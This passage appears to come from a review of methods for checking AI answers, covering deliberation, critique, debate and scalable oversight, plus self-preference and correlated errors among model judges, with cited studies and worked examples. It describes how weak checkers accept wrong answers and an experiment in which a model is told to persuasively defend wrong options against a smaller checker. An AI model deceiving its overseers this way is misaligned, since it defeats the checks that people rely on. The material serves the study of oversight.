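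Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, extend the theory to verifiers who make mistakes. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, c the lowest chance that the verifier performs a check correctly, and a the lowest chance that an honest prover replies adequately. If these limits hold in every round, whatever happened earlier, then over n rounds:

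chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (a × c)ⁿ

The limit on false acceptance and the guaranteed pass rate for true claims both fall as the number of rounds, n, rises. In the paper's version of the matrix example, q is 0.5, and a and c are about 0.99. Five rounds limit false acceptance to 3.3% and ensure that at least 91% of true claims pass. With ten rounds, the figures are 0.1% and 83%. Extra questions can therefore cause more true claims to be rejected, even when the method works as intended.

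When the checker is a language model, q is not guaranteed to be below 1. The matrix check works because each round uses new randomness and doesn't depend on the verifier's knowledge, but a model that lacks the relevant chemistry knowledge in the first round still lacks it in the fifth. Suppose a checker reviews 100 wrong answers. Fifty are on topics where it catches half of the remaining errors in each round, and the other 50 are on topics where it catches none. After one round, 75 wrong answers remain. About 62 remain after two rounds and about 52 after five, and more rounds will never bring the number below 50. If each round also wrongly fails 2% of the right answers, about a tenth of them will have been rejected after five rounds.

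Sedoc and colleagues compared two models as checkers of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. When the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did the checking, the dialogues averaged 1.9 rounds of challenge. When the much stronger GPT-5.5-pro did it, with up to six fresh attempts at each question, they averaged 14.3. The extra questioning raised the share of answers accepted from 57% to 75%, but it didn't make the accepted answers more reliable, since 97.3% of them were right in both cases.

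### Results on GPQA Diamond

The main experiment used the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers. Haiku accepted 77% of the answers without a change, and 84.2% of those were right. Sedoc and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt that told the checker to challenge answers by default. They compared both versions with self-consistency, which accepted an answer only if eight samples from Sonnet all agreed. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

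| Method | Answers accepted | Right | Wrong | Precision | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation, standard prompt | 152 | 128 | 24 | 84.2% | about 3 |
| Deliberation, strict prompt | 129 | 116 | 13 | 89.9% | about 6 |
| Eight samples agree | 142 | 130 | 12 | 91.5% | 8 |
| Strict deliberation and eight samples | 107 | 103 | 4 | 96.3% | about 14 |

The standard version looks weak next to simpler alternatives. Sonnet's final answers were right 76.8% of the time, so accepting all of them unread would have lowered precision by only seven points. Sonnet ended with 46 wrong answers, and Haiku accepted 24 of them. Asking Sonnet eight times let through half as many wrong answers and slightly more right ones, although it took more than twice as many calls. The strict version comes closer to the eight-sample results, but it still accepted fewer right answers and one more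 wrong one.

The eight samples have to be independent, and there have to be enough of them. Another method in the comparison had Sonnet critique and recheck its own answer, and treated the answer as reliable if it didn't change. Sonnet kept 93% of its answers, and 82.6% of those were right, barely above the method's overall accuracy of 82.3%.

Combining resampling with questioning is the most promising idea in the paper. All eight samples agreed on 12 wrong answers and 130 right ones. Strict deliberation withheld acceptance from eight of the wrong answers and 27 of the right ones. Questioning therefore caught some of the repeated errors that resampling can't expose, which supports the view of Sedoc and colleagues that the two methods measure different things. Twelve errors is a small sample, however, and a user who required both tests would have accepted only 54% of the answers.

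The strict version was least reliable in chemistry, the subject of the octatriene question. It accepted about half of the chemistry answers, and 80% of those were right, compared with 96% of the physics answers it accepted. About nine of the 13 wrong answers it accepted were in chemistry.

It's hard to say how good this pair of models is, because results differ between the published runs. In another standard run, reported in the paper's appendix, Haiku accepted only 108 answers, of which 93.5% were right. Zhang and colleagues use that run in their later paper and report that Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong initial answers (15%) and 101 of its 151 right ones (67%). The difference between 152 and 108 acceptances is far too large to be chance, so some detail of the set-up probably changed. The method's error rates are likely to depend on such details.

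The questioning also did little to correct answers. Sonnet began with 151 right answers and ended with 147. GPT-5.4, checked by its smaller version GPT-5.4-mini, went from 153 to 154. On these questions, the method was useful for choosing which answers to trust. The GPT pair was more cautious. It accepted 85 answers, and only two of those were wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Haiku against deliberate deception. They told Sonnet to defend a wrong option on every question, and Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 defences (6%). When they also told Sonnet that the checker was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing, Haiku accepted 18 (9%). Haiku accepted Sonnet's honest mistakes more often (15%), probably because those cluster on questions that are hard for both models, whereas the planted errors covered every question, including easy ones where a wrong option is simple to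 refute. A checker's results on planted errors may therefore overstate how well it catches honest mistakes.

### When the checker is out of its depth

The same pair of models did much worse on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Sonnet's first answer was right on only 96 of them. Haiku accepted 158 answers without a change, and 15.2% of those were right, compared with 22.3% of the rest. Sedoc and colleagues call this difference the gap. Here it was −7.1 points, meaning that the answers Haiku accepted were right less often than the ones it didn't.

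Their explanation is that Haiku could form a challenge only where it had some relevant knowledge, and accepted arguments it could not assess. That is plausible, but the reversal itself is uncertain, because the 95% interval Zhang and colleagues calculate for the gap, −13.9 to +0.1, just includes zero. Faulty answer keys, which are common in this exam, add noise. It is safer to conclude that Haiku's acceptance provided no useful information on these questions.

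Stronger models did better. With GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro checking, 59.0% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 31.0% of the others. The checker still accepted 110 of the 298 answers that were wrong from the start. The gap was +27.9 points overall, but it varied widely by subject. It was +49.1 in mathematics and −24.3 in engineering, though engineering had only 25 questions.

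Sedoc and colleagues conclude that the collapse of the gap is "a ground-truth-free signal" that a checker has reached the limit of its competence. This can't be right as stated, because the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of the rest, and calculating either figure requires knowing which answers are correct. The same three researchers say in the later paper that computing the gap requires correctness labels. A user without an answer key would see 158 acceptances, with no sign that they were worthless.

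A user without a key can see how often a checker accepts answers, but that rate is a poor guide to how many of the accepted answers are right. GPT-5.4-mini accepted just 43% of answers on GPQA Diamond, and 97.6% of those were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonnet 4.6 accepted 67% of the answers by Claude Opus 4.6, and only 41.4% of those were right. To estimate this share, the user needs a sample of similar questions with known answers. Given the engineering result, the sample should come from the same subject.

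One partial test works without a key, at least on multiple-choice questions. It applies the logic of Fluri and colleagues to the checker. The user tells the checked model to defend each option in turn, in separate sessions, and has the checker judge every defence. Only one option can be right, so a checker that accepts two has made at least one mistake. A checker that accepts three options out of four on most questions is no use. One that accepts a single option each time has passed the test, but it may still be accepting the wrong one.

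### Screening answers to unsolved questions

Some questions have no key because nobody has answered them. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 such questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with about three million unanswered questions and kept those that had gone at least two years without an answer despite many views and votes. Models and human reviewers also had to judge the questions clear and difficult. Most of the 500 are in mathematics, science or technology.

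The checker puts each model-written answer to these questions through three checks. First, it infers the question from the answer alone and compares it with the real one, to catch answers that stray from the question. Second, it looks for factual and logical errors. Third, it judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It runs each check three times, and the answer must pass every time.

Nie and colleagues tested this method on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, without showing the checkers the answer key. Only 65 were right. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages, and some rows are missing a few verdicts.

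| Checker and method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one simple question | 59 | 386 | 13% |
| o3, one simple question | 51 | 195 | 21% |
| o3, three checks, three times each | 22 | 49 | 31% |
| o3, three checks, five times each | 16 | 45 | 26% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three checks, both must pass | 16 | 24 | 40% |

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was simply asked whether an answer was correct, it accepted nearly every answer. The structured checks were far stricter, and the best combination accepted only 5.5% of the wrong answers, but it also rejected three quarters of the right ones. Most of the answers it accepted were still wrong, because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by nearly seven to one. Running each check five times instead of three made the checker less useful, because the checker then rejected four more wrong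 answers but also six more right ones.

At least one model's answer passed the screen for 144 of the 500 unsolved questions. Specialists, including some of the people who had originally asked the questions, were able to check answers to 91 of these and found correct answers to 10. That is 11%, but the sample leans towards wrong answers because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. If every unchecked question had a correct answer, the share would be 44%, and if none did, it would be 7%. Either way, most of the answers that passed were wrong. The models date from 2025, and today's would presumably give more right answers, which alone would raise the screen's precision.

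The ten successes still have some value because each one answers a question that had gone unanswered for years. The screen also reduced the number of questions the specialists had to look at from 500 to 144, though nobody knows how many right answers it rejected.

Many of the wrong answers that got past the checkers cited references that don't exist. The checkers had no web access, so they could judge only whether a citation looked plausible. Asking in separate sessions who wrote each reference, as Agrawal and colleagues did, might have exposed some of the fabrications. A web search, which a non-expert can do in a minute, would have exposed nearly all of them. If a cited paper does exist, someone still has to read it and decide whether it supports the answer.

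## Adding a critic or an opposing model

The methods described so far leave the checker to think of its own objections. That is hard when the checker knows less than the model it is checking, as Claude Haiku's results on Humanity's Last Exam showed. A second strong model could supply the objections, and the checker would only have to decide whether they are sound. Even if a checker would never have questioned how the ends of the octatriene turn, it might still follow an explanation of the mistake.

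### Consultancy, critique and debate

Researchers have tried three arrangements, which differ in who addresses the checker and what it reads before giving a verdict.

| Arrangement | Who argues | What the checker reads |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One model argues for an answer | The case for that answer, and sometimes replies to the checker's questions |
| Critique | A second model looks for flaws in the answer | The answer and the criticism |
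| Debate | Two models argue against each other | Both sides' arguments, often over several rounds |

Prover-verifier deliberation is close to consultancy, since only the checked model argues for an answer. In consultancy experiments, researchers often assign the consultant an answer to defend, and half the time that answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of human consultancies in which many of the judges' errors occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

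Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute, because its defender has to justify every step while an opponent needs to refute only one. If so, an honest debater would usually win, even when the judge could not have answered the question alone.

The main objection is that the critic, like the checker, can miss the flaw in a long argument. Suppose a derivation has 200 independent steps, each of which looks 99.5% certain. The chance that all of them are right is only 37%, so the critic has good reason to doubt the result but can't show that any particular step is wrong. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

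Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, raise the related worry that some knowledge is hard to put into words. A model may recognise the most likely next word in a text from patterns it can't describe, while a less likely word has a clear argument in its favour. Debate could then reward the answer that is easier to defend.

### Hidden texts and closed questions

Debate had its early successes on tasks where the checker lacked information. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) mainly used questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the checker could not. The checker's verdicts were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

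*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of two-option questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the debating, and the checkers were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models. For three of the sets, the debaters had an article that the checker couldn't see, and a tool confirmed that their quotations from it were genuine. All but the weakest checker did better after a debate than on their own. Every checker did better still when it read the article itself, so when the evidence is available, it's probably better to give it to the checker directly.

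Another five sets contained closed questions, for which the debaters had no extra information. They covered GPQA, general exam questions, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions. In the pooled results for these sets, debate made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate than it was when answering alone and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B, the weakest checker, and of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was no weaker than the debaters.

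Debate beat consultancy on closed questions, but the comparison favored debate because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time, whereas a debate always includes a model defending the right one. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked only at cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself, and compared them with debates in which one side did the same. Overall accuracy on closed questions was then about equal. With debate, checkers rejected more of the model's wrong choices, but also more of its right ones.

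Results with newer models are still mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people gained from debate but not from consultancy. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a checker from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a cooperative alternative, in which the two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest checkers scored about 6 points higher with this method than with debate, but two stronger groups scored about 3 to 4 points lower.

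### Models that argued badly for wrong answers

A fair test of debate needs persuasive defenders of wrong answers, and these can be hard to find. Researchers at New York University asked people who couldn't program which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. In some sessions two models argued for different outputs, and in others one model argued for a randomly chosen output. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* explains why the team dropped the project after two pilots, each with five participants and 20 sessions.

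On easy questions, GPT-4 Turbo couldn't argue competently for a wrong output. The team moved to harder questions and Claude 3 Opus, but that model refused to help when a prompt hinted at misleading anyone, and it made obvious mistakes on both sides. Participants did so well with a single consultant that debate had little deception to protect them from. The team therefore did not count the outcome as evidence against debate. It would have been equally poor evidence in favour, because success against a model that deceives badly is little indication of how debate would work against a skilled one.

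### A critic for programs and logic puzzles

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoided this difficulty by not assigning sides. The checked model solved a problem, and a second copy of it read the solution and said whether it agreed. Both then argued for two rounds, and a weaker checker judged the solution. In the consultancy condition, the checked model defended its solution without a critic. In both conditions, the checker could see the whole problem and the solution.

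One task was to write programs for 976 competition problems from the CodeContests+ collection, where hidden tests decide whether a program is correct. The other was to solve the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids of coloured cells and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

The team scored checkers by macro-F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight even if one kind is rarer. It is the average of two scores:

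F1 for right answers = 2 × right answers accepted ÷ (2 × right answers accepted + all mistaken verdicts)

F1 for wrong answers = 2 × wrong answers rejected ÷ (2 × wrong answers rejected + all mistaken verdicts)

Out of every 100 programs by Qwen3.5-122B, the checker in the consultancy condition accepted about 70 correct ones and 16 incorrect ones, and rejected about 10 incorrect ones and 3.5 correct ones. Its F1 score was 0.88 for correct programs and 0.52 for incorrect ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.70. After debate, macro-F1 was 0.83.

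| Checked model and critic | Checker | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 61% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 70% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 42% | 42% |
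| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 38% | 43% |

(The last two columns are approximate and follow from the study's error counts.)

The gains in the first three pairings came mainly from rejecting more wrong answers. Debate caused few new rejections of right answers. But Claude Opus 4.5 still accepted nearly half of the wrong puzzle solutions.

The gain from debate over consultancy depends on the checker's instructions and size. The first checker was told to distrust the checked model's defence and to work through an example itself. Elasky and colleagues found that removing these instructions raised the checker's score in consultancy and left its score in debate almost unchanged, which halved the gain to 7.3 points. With the original instructions and a checker as large as the critic, the gain was 3.3 points. With both changes, it was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. The team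 did not repeat the puzzle tests with simpler instructions.

Elasky and Nakasako had earlier reported mostly negative results, with debate doing worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Faulty answer keys explain part of this. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, checkers seemed to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the programs. But a later review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. One task was to produce a series covering 1 to 10 January inclusive, but only programs that returned nine entries could pass its test. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the checker's acceptance of them was counted as an error.

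The rebuttals in the 2026 study made little difference. In the three successful pairings, the checker reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time when it saw only the solution and the critic's first message. This shorter version, which is critique rather than debate, cost about a quarter to a half as much. Kenton and colleagues had also found no benefit from extra rounds. Elasky and colleagues caution that rebuttals might still be useful in training, which they did not test.

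### When the critic knows more than the checker

In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at judging solutions than at producing them, but debate helped in only three. In those three, the critic was better than the checker alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, while in the other two it was no better. In the largest Qwen pairing, for example, the critic's own verdicts had a macro-F1 of about 0.86, compared with 0.66 for the checker when it saw only the solution.

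Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish this rule, but it makes sense, since a critic can't pass on knowledge it doesn't have. In the successful pairings, checkers that had read the criticism scored within 3 points of the critic, so a user could have used the critic's verdict directly. A user who doesn't trust the critic would still have a reason to keep the checker. However, no critic in this study was instructed to mislead, so the results don't show how well the checkers would have resisted one that was.

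### Testing a criticism or deferring to it

A checker can test a critic's claim or accept it without testing it.

One of the programming problems is to build a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to s. (A point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it.) The checked model's program rejected s as too small only if it was less than n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other points hang directly from the root. The root's subtree then has n points, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one. For n = 3 the minimum is 5, but the program would accept s = 3. The checker had passed this program when it saw no criticism. After reading the critic's argument, it derived the minimum again, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program.

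In another case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was 0. The program printed 4 instead of 1. The checker, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table stating that the program had a special rule for 0, which it didn't, and dismissed the criticism with 99% confidence. Tracing three lines of code would have confirmed the criticism.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts to see how often checkers did their own testing. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B did its own testing for 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%. Checkers in the successful pairings nearly always did their own testing. No person checked Claude's labels, but the drop is too large for a few labelling errors to explain.

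The same difference can arise with the octatriene. Suppose the checked model argues that the two ends of the chain turn the same way when heated, which gives the trans ring, and two critics object.

According to the first critic, the six electrons fill three orbitals, and the third changes sign twice along the chain. Both ends therefore have the same sign on the upper face. A bond forms where matching signs meet, so the ends must turn in opposite directions, which puts the methyl groups on the same side. A checker unfamiliar with this rule can look up the orbital's signs (+ + − − + +) and count the changes. It can also test the method on the known case of four electrons, where the highest filled orbital changes sign once. The ends should then turn the same way on heating, as organic chemistry textbooks confirm.

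The second critic says that specialists have long known that subtle electronic effects override the simple analysis in molecules like this one, and that the trans ring doesn't form. This critic also reaches the right verdict, but offers no number, source or step that the checker could test. If the checked model had correctly answered "cis", the critic could have made the same argument against the cis ring just as convincingly. The most useful reply is to ask which effect it is, how large it is and who measured it.

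A checker that tests a program can also wrongly reject it. In one debate about a correct program, the checked model and the critic both concluded that the program worked, but the checker rejected it over a bug that didn't exist. The line just above the place where the checker reported the bug prevented it. The instructions to look for a failing example may have encouraged this error, so a checker's counterexamples also need checking, preferably by running the code.

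### How often critics find the real error

*FindTheFlaws* is closer to graduate chemistry than programs and grid puzzles are, because it includes 191 questions from GPQA Diamond, each with a correct worked solution and a flawed one. A model drafted the flawed solutions, and experts rewrote most of them to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with a search engine. The experts also marked the step where the first error occurs. Recchia and colleagues asked models whether each solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong. Another model compared the replies with the experts' notes.

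| Critic | Flawed solutions rejected | First error identified | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 42% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 62% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 53% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 41% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 31% | 46% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected nearly every flawed solution, but in more than 40% of cases it did so without identifying the marked error. It also found fault with most correct solutions. A checker that deferred to this critic would reject many correct answers, and one that tested its criticisms would often test the wrong step.

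Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with newer models for the conference version of *FindTheFlaws*. The best model, o3, identified the first error in 69% of the flawed GPQA solutions. Even when o3 could compare the flawed solution with the correct one, its choice of first error matched the experts' only 79% of the time. People and models can disagree about where an argument first goes wrong, so 69% is closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

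The errors in these solutions were planted, but another part of *FindTheFlaws* uses mistakes GPT-4 made when answering medical exam questions. The best model described the same problem as the expert reviewer in 80% of the flawed answers, while a second clinician did so in 34%. Critics had more trouble with bad arguments for true conclusions. When an argument was right about whether a program worked but its reasoning was faulty, the best model found the fault 40% of the time.

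A critic may be worse at catching mistakes that it could have made itself. Elasky and colleagues used a copy of the checked model as the critic. Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed about a fifth of the wrong puzzle solutions, and Claude Opus 4.6 endorsed about half. In most of the endorsements the team reviewed, the critic had adopted the checked model's reading of the puzzle and then confirmed that the solution fitted it.

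## Choosing checkers that do not share the checked model's mistakes

A copy of Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed wrong puzzle solutions from the same model and judged about half of them correct. A different checker might have caught the errors the copy missed, but which checker to choose depends on why the copy missed them.

Suppose a model wrongly answers that heating the octatriene gives the trans ring, and the checker agrees. The checker may have favoured the answer because it resembles the checker's own writing, which is called self-preference. The two models may instead share the error that both ends of the chain turn the same way on heating, and rewording the answer would not remove that error. Or the checker may have correctly matched the answer to an answer key that listed "trans" because a similar model had written the key. People call all three problems "circularity", but a remedy for one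 may do nothing for the others.

### Favouring familiar text

A checker can favour its own text without recognising it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges tend to prefer text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A model usually finds its own text very predictable, and it is likely to find text by related models nearly as predictable.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families choose between answers to everyday chat prompts. The models judged answers from their own family and from other families, but never their own. To control for answer quality, the researchers compared how the same family's answers did under different judges. Counting a tie as half a win, Qwen's answers won 62% of comparisons judged by Qwen models and 54% of those judged by the other three families. This same-family advantage ranged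 from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points across the four families, and more than half of it disappeared once the researchers controlled for how predictable each text was to the judge. Presentation order was a bigger problem, since swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55% of comparisons.

On technical questions, a judge may prefer its own answer because the answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how strongly a judge voted for its own answer when that answer was the worse of the two. They then replaced it with another model's bad answer to the same question and measured again. On exam questions from MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of winning on average, and gave other models' wrong answers almost the same chance. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62% and other models' about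 43%. Across the study's 37,448 comparisons, this control removed about 90% of the apparent self-preference.

Most of the time, then, these judges had trouble telling good answers from bad ones, whoever had written them, so their verdicts are still unreliable. The control also removes the effect of shared errors, because a judge that rates a wrong answer as correct will favor it regardless of its author. A model can therefore show little self-preference, in the narrow sense of favoring answers because they are its own, and still be a poor checker of its own work.

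Models can favor their own outputs even when judging objective requirements. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether outputs met requirements that a program could test. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed failed requirements in its own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated models. For simple instructions such as "no commas", the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two clearly differed from 1. For computer programs, most were above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20.

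GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of programs, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio is high partly because a strong model's bugs are hard for any judge to find, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 when Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty. A judge can find a comma without understanding how the text came about, but to find a bug in its own program, GPT-5 has to work out something that it got wrong the first time. The high ratio therefore looks more like a result of shared error than of favouritism, although the study doesn't separate the two.

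*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but were more inclined to favour the wrong answers they did give. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, checkers favoured their own answers more strongly, on average, when those answers were wrong. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced the problem in the 2025 study. With their control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped less consistently, and Qwen models sometimes favoured their own answers more after reasoning.

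### How often two checkers are wrong together

A second checker helps only when it rejects wrong answers that the first one accepts. Gorbett and colleagues use a standard result from probability to calculate how often both accept the same wrong answer.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the two checkers' false acceptance rates. For each wrong answer, write 1 for a checker that accepts it and 0 for one that rejects it. The product of the two numbers is 1 only if both accept, so the average product is the shared-error rate. Subtracting p₁p₂, the rate expected if the errors were independent, gives the covariance. The error correlation r is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

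shared-error rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With false acceptance rates of 10% and 5% and an error correlation of 0.3, the first term is 0.5% and the second is about 2%, so both checkers accept about 2.5% of the wrong answers. That is about five times the rate for independent errors. The rate can't exceed 5%, because the stricter checker accepts only 5% of the wrong answers. It reaches 5% when the correlation is about 0.69, the maximum for these two error rates.

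Out of 1,000 wrong answers, the first checker accepts 100. The second checker rejects 95 of those 100 if the two checkers' errors are independent, 75 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and 50 in the worst case.

The most different checker isn't always the best choice. Suppose the first checker again has a false acceptance rate of 10%, and there are two candidates for the second. One is related to the first checker, accepts 5% of wrong answers, and has an error correlation of 0.4. The other is unrelated and has a correlation of only 0.2, but accepts 15% of wrong answers. The formula gives a shared-error rate of 3.1% with the related checker and 3.6% with the unrelated one, because the unrelated checker's higher false acceptance rate outweighs its lower correlation.

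### How alike models' mistakes are

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), a measure of similarity between models. CAPA uses the formula for Cohen's kappa but redefines observed and chance agreement.

For a multiple-choice question, observed agreement is how often two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

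For example, two models might each be 70% accurate on four-option questions and always put all their probability on one option. By chance, both would be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, with a third of those wrong answers matching, so chance agreement is 52%. If the models actually agree on 76% of questions, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. Models that miss the same questions but choose different wrong options get a lower score than models that choose the same ones. This matters for checking because a checker that would choose a different wrong option will probably still reject the answer it is checking.

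Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). After Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy, similarity still correlated with score for every judge, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

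These correlations could arise without favouritism. A judge that answered each question itself and accepted any matching answer would produce the same pattern, because a similar model's wrong answers match the judge's more often.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. This agreement was more frequent between more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models.

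Some of this agreement has benign causes. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Errors in the answer key also make two models that are both right appear to share a mistake, which affects accurate models most. Both studies tested models that are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed. Still, the trend is a reason not to assume that better models will automatically be better at checking each other.

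### When a model wrote the key or the rubric

Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. This overrated models that were less accurate than the judge, particularly models related to it, and underrated models that were more accurate.

Suppose a judge's answers are used as the key for 100 questions, and 80 of them are right. A weaker model is right on 60 questions, including 55 that the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 15 questions and give the same wrong answer on nine of them. The weaker model therefore matches the key on 55 + 9 = 64 questions, so its score is four points too high. A stronger model is right on 90 questions, including 76 that the judge also gets right, and both are wrong on six. Even if they give the same wrong answer on four of those six, the stronger model scores only 76 + 4 = 80. It loses 14 points on questions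 where it is right and the judge is wrong, and gains only four from shared errors.

A vote among several models can produce a better answer key, especially if the models come from different families. *X-Coder* (2026) uses votes among model-written solutions to set the expected outputs for programming problems. With four solutions per problem, using two from DeepSeek-R1 and two from Qwen3-235B made the expected outputs 2.64 percentage points more accurate than using four from DeepSeek-R1. Errors remained, and *X-Coder* cautions that voting across families can't rule out mistakes that both families make.

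Rubrics raise the same concern. In QEDBench, GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the rubrics that it and six other checkers then used, and its marks came closest to the experts'. Gonzalez and colleagues reply that experts revised the drafts and that checkers hardly favoured proofs by related models. The revisions are a good safeguard, but the second point doesn't resolve the concern, because GPT-5.2 Pro could have marked every model's proofs equally fairly and still had an advantage over the other checkers from using rubrics it had drafted.

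*Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* recommends dividing the work more strictly, with human experts deciding what an answer must contain and the model only looking for those points. It suggests that people write the first version of the list and models extend it, since people who only review a model's draft may approve it without thinking. For the octatriene question, the expert's list could be as short as "six electrons", "the ends turn in opposite directions" and "cis". A checker with the mistaken rule could still use that list correctly.

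### Whether a different family helps

The usual advice is to choose a checker from a different model family, which normally means a different developer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) supports this advice with the largest comparison so far, covering 37 models and nine question sets, including GPQA. It measured a checker's benefit as the precision of the accepted answers minus the checked model's own accuracy. The benefit was smallest when models checked themselves, somewhat larger when they checked others in their family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

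Training models to reason increased the share of their own wrong answers that they accepted, but made them better at checking models from other families. One likely reason they accept more of their own wrong answers is that they already check their work while answering, so the mistakes that remain are ones they have already failed to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by older Llama and Qwen models.

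The comparison probably overstates the benefit of checking across families. Lu and colleagues averaged each checker's results over all the models it checked. When a strong model checks itself, it sees only a strong model's mistakes, but its cross-family results include many mistakes by weaker models, which are easier to catch. The benefit was also smaller on knowledge-based question sets such as GPQA than on mathematics and logic, because checking a fact requires much the same knowledge as recalling it.

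Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors directly and found much less benefit. They gave the same true and false claims to 15 open models from five families. To compare families, they took each verdict from a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, instead of from the model's written reply. They fitted both mass-mean and logistic probes.

| Probe | Pairing | Error correlation | False claims that both accepted |
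|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
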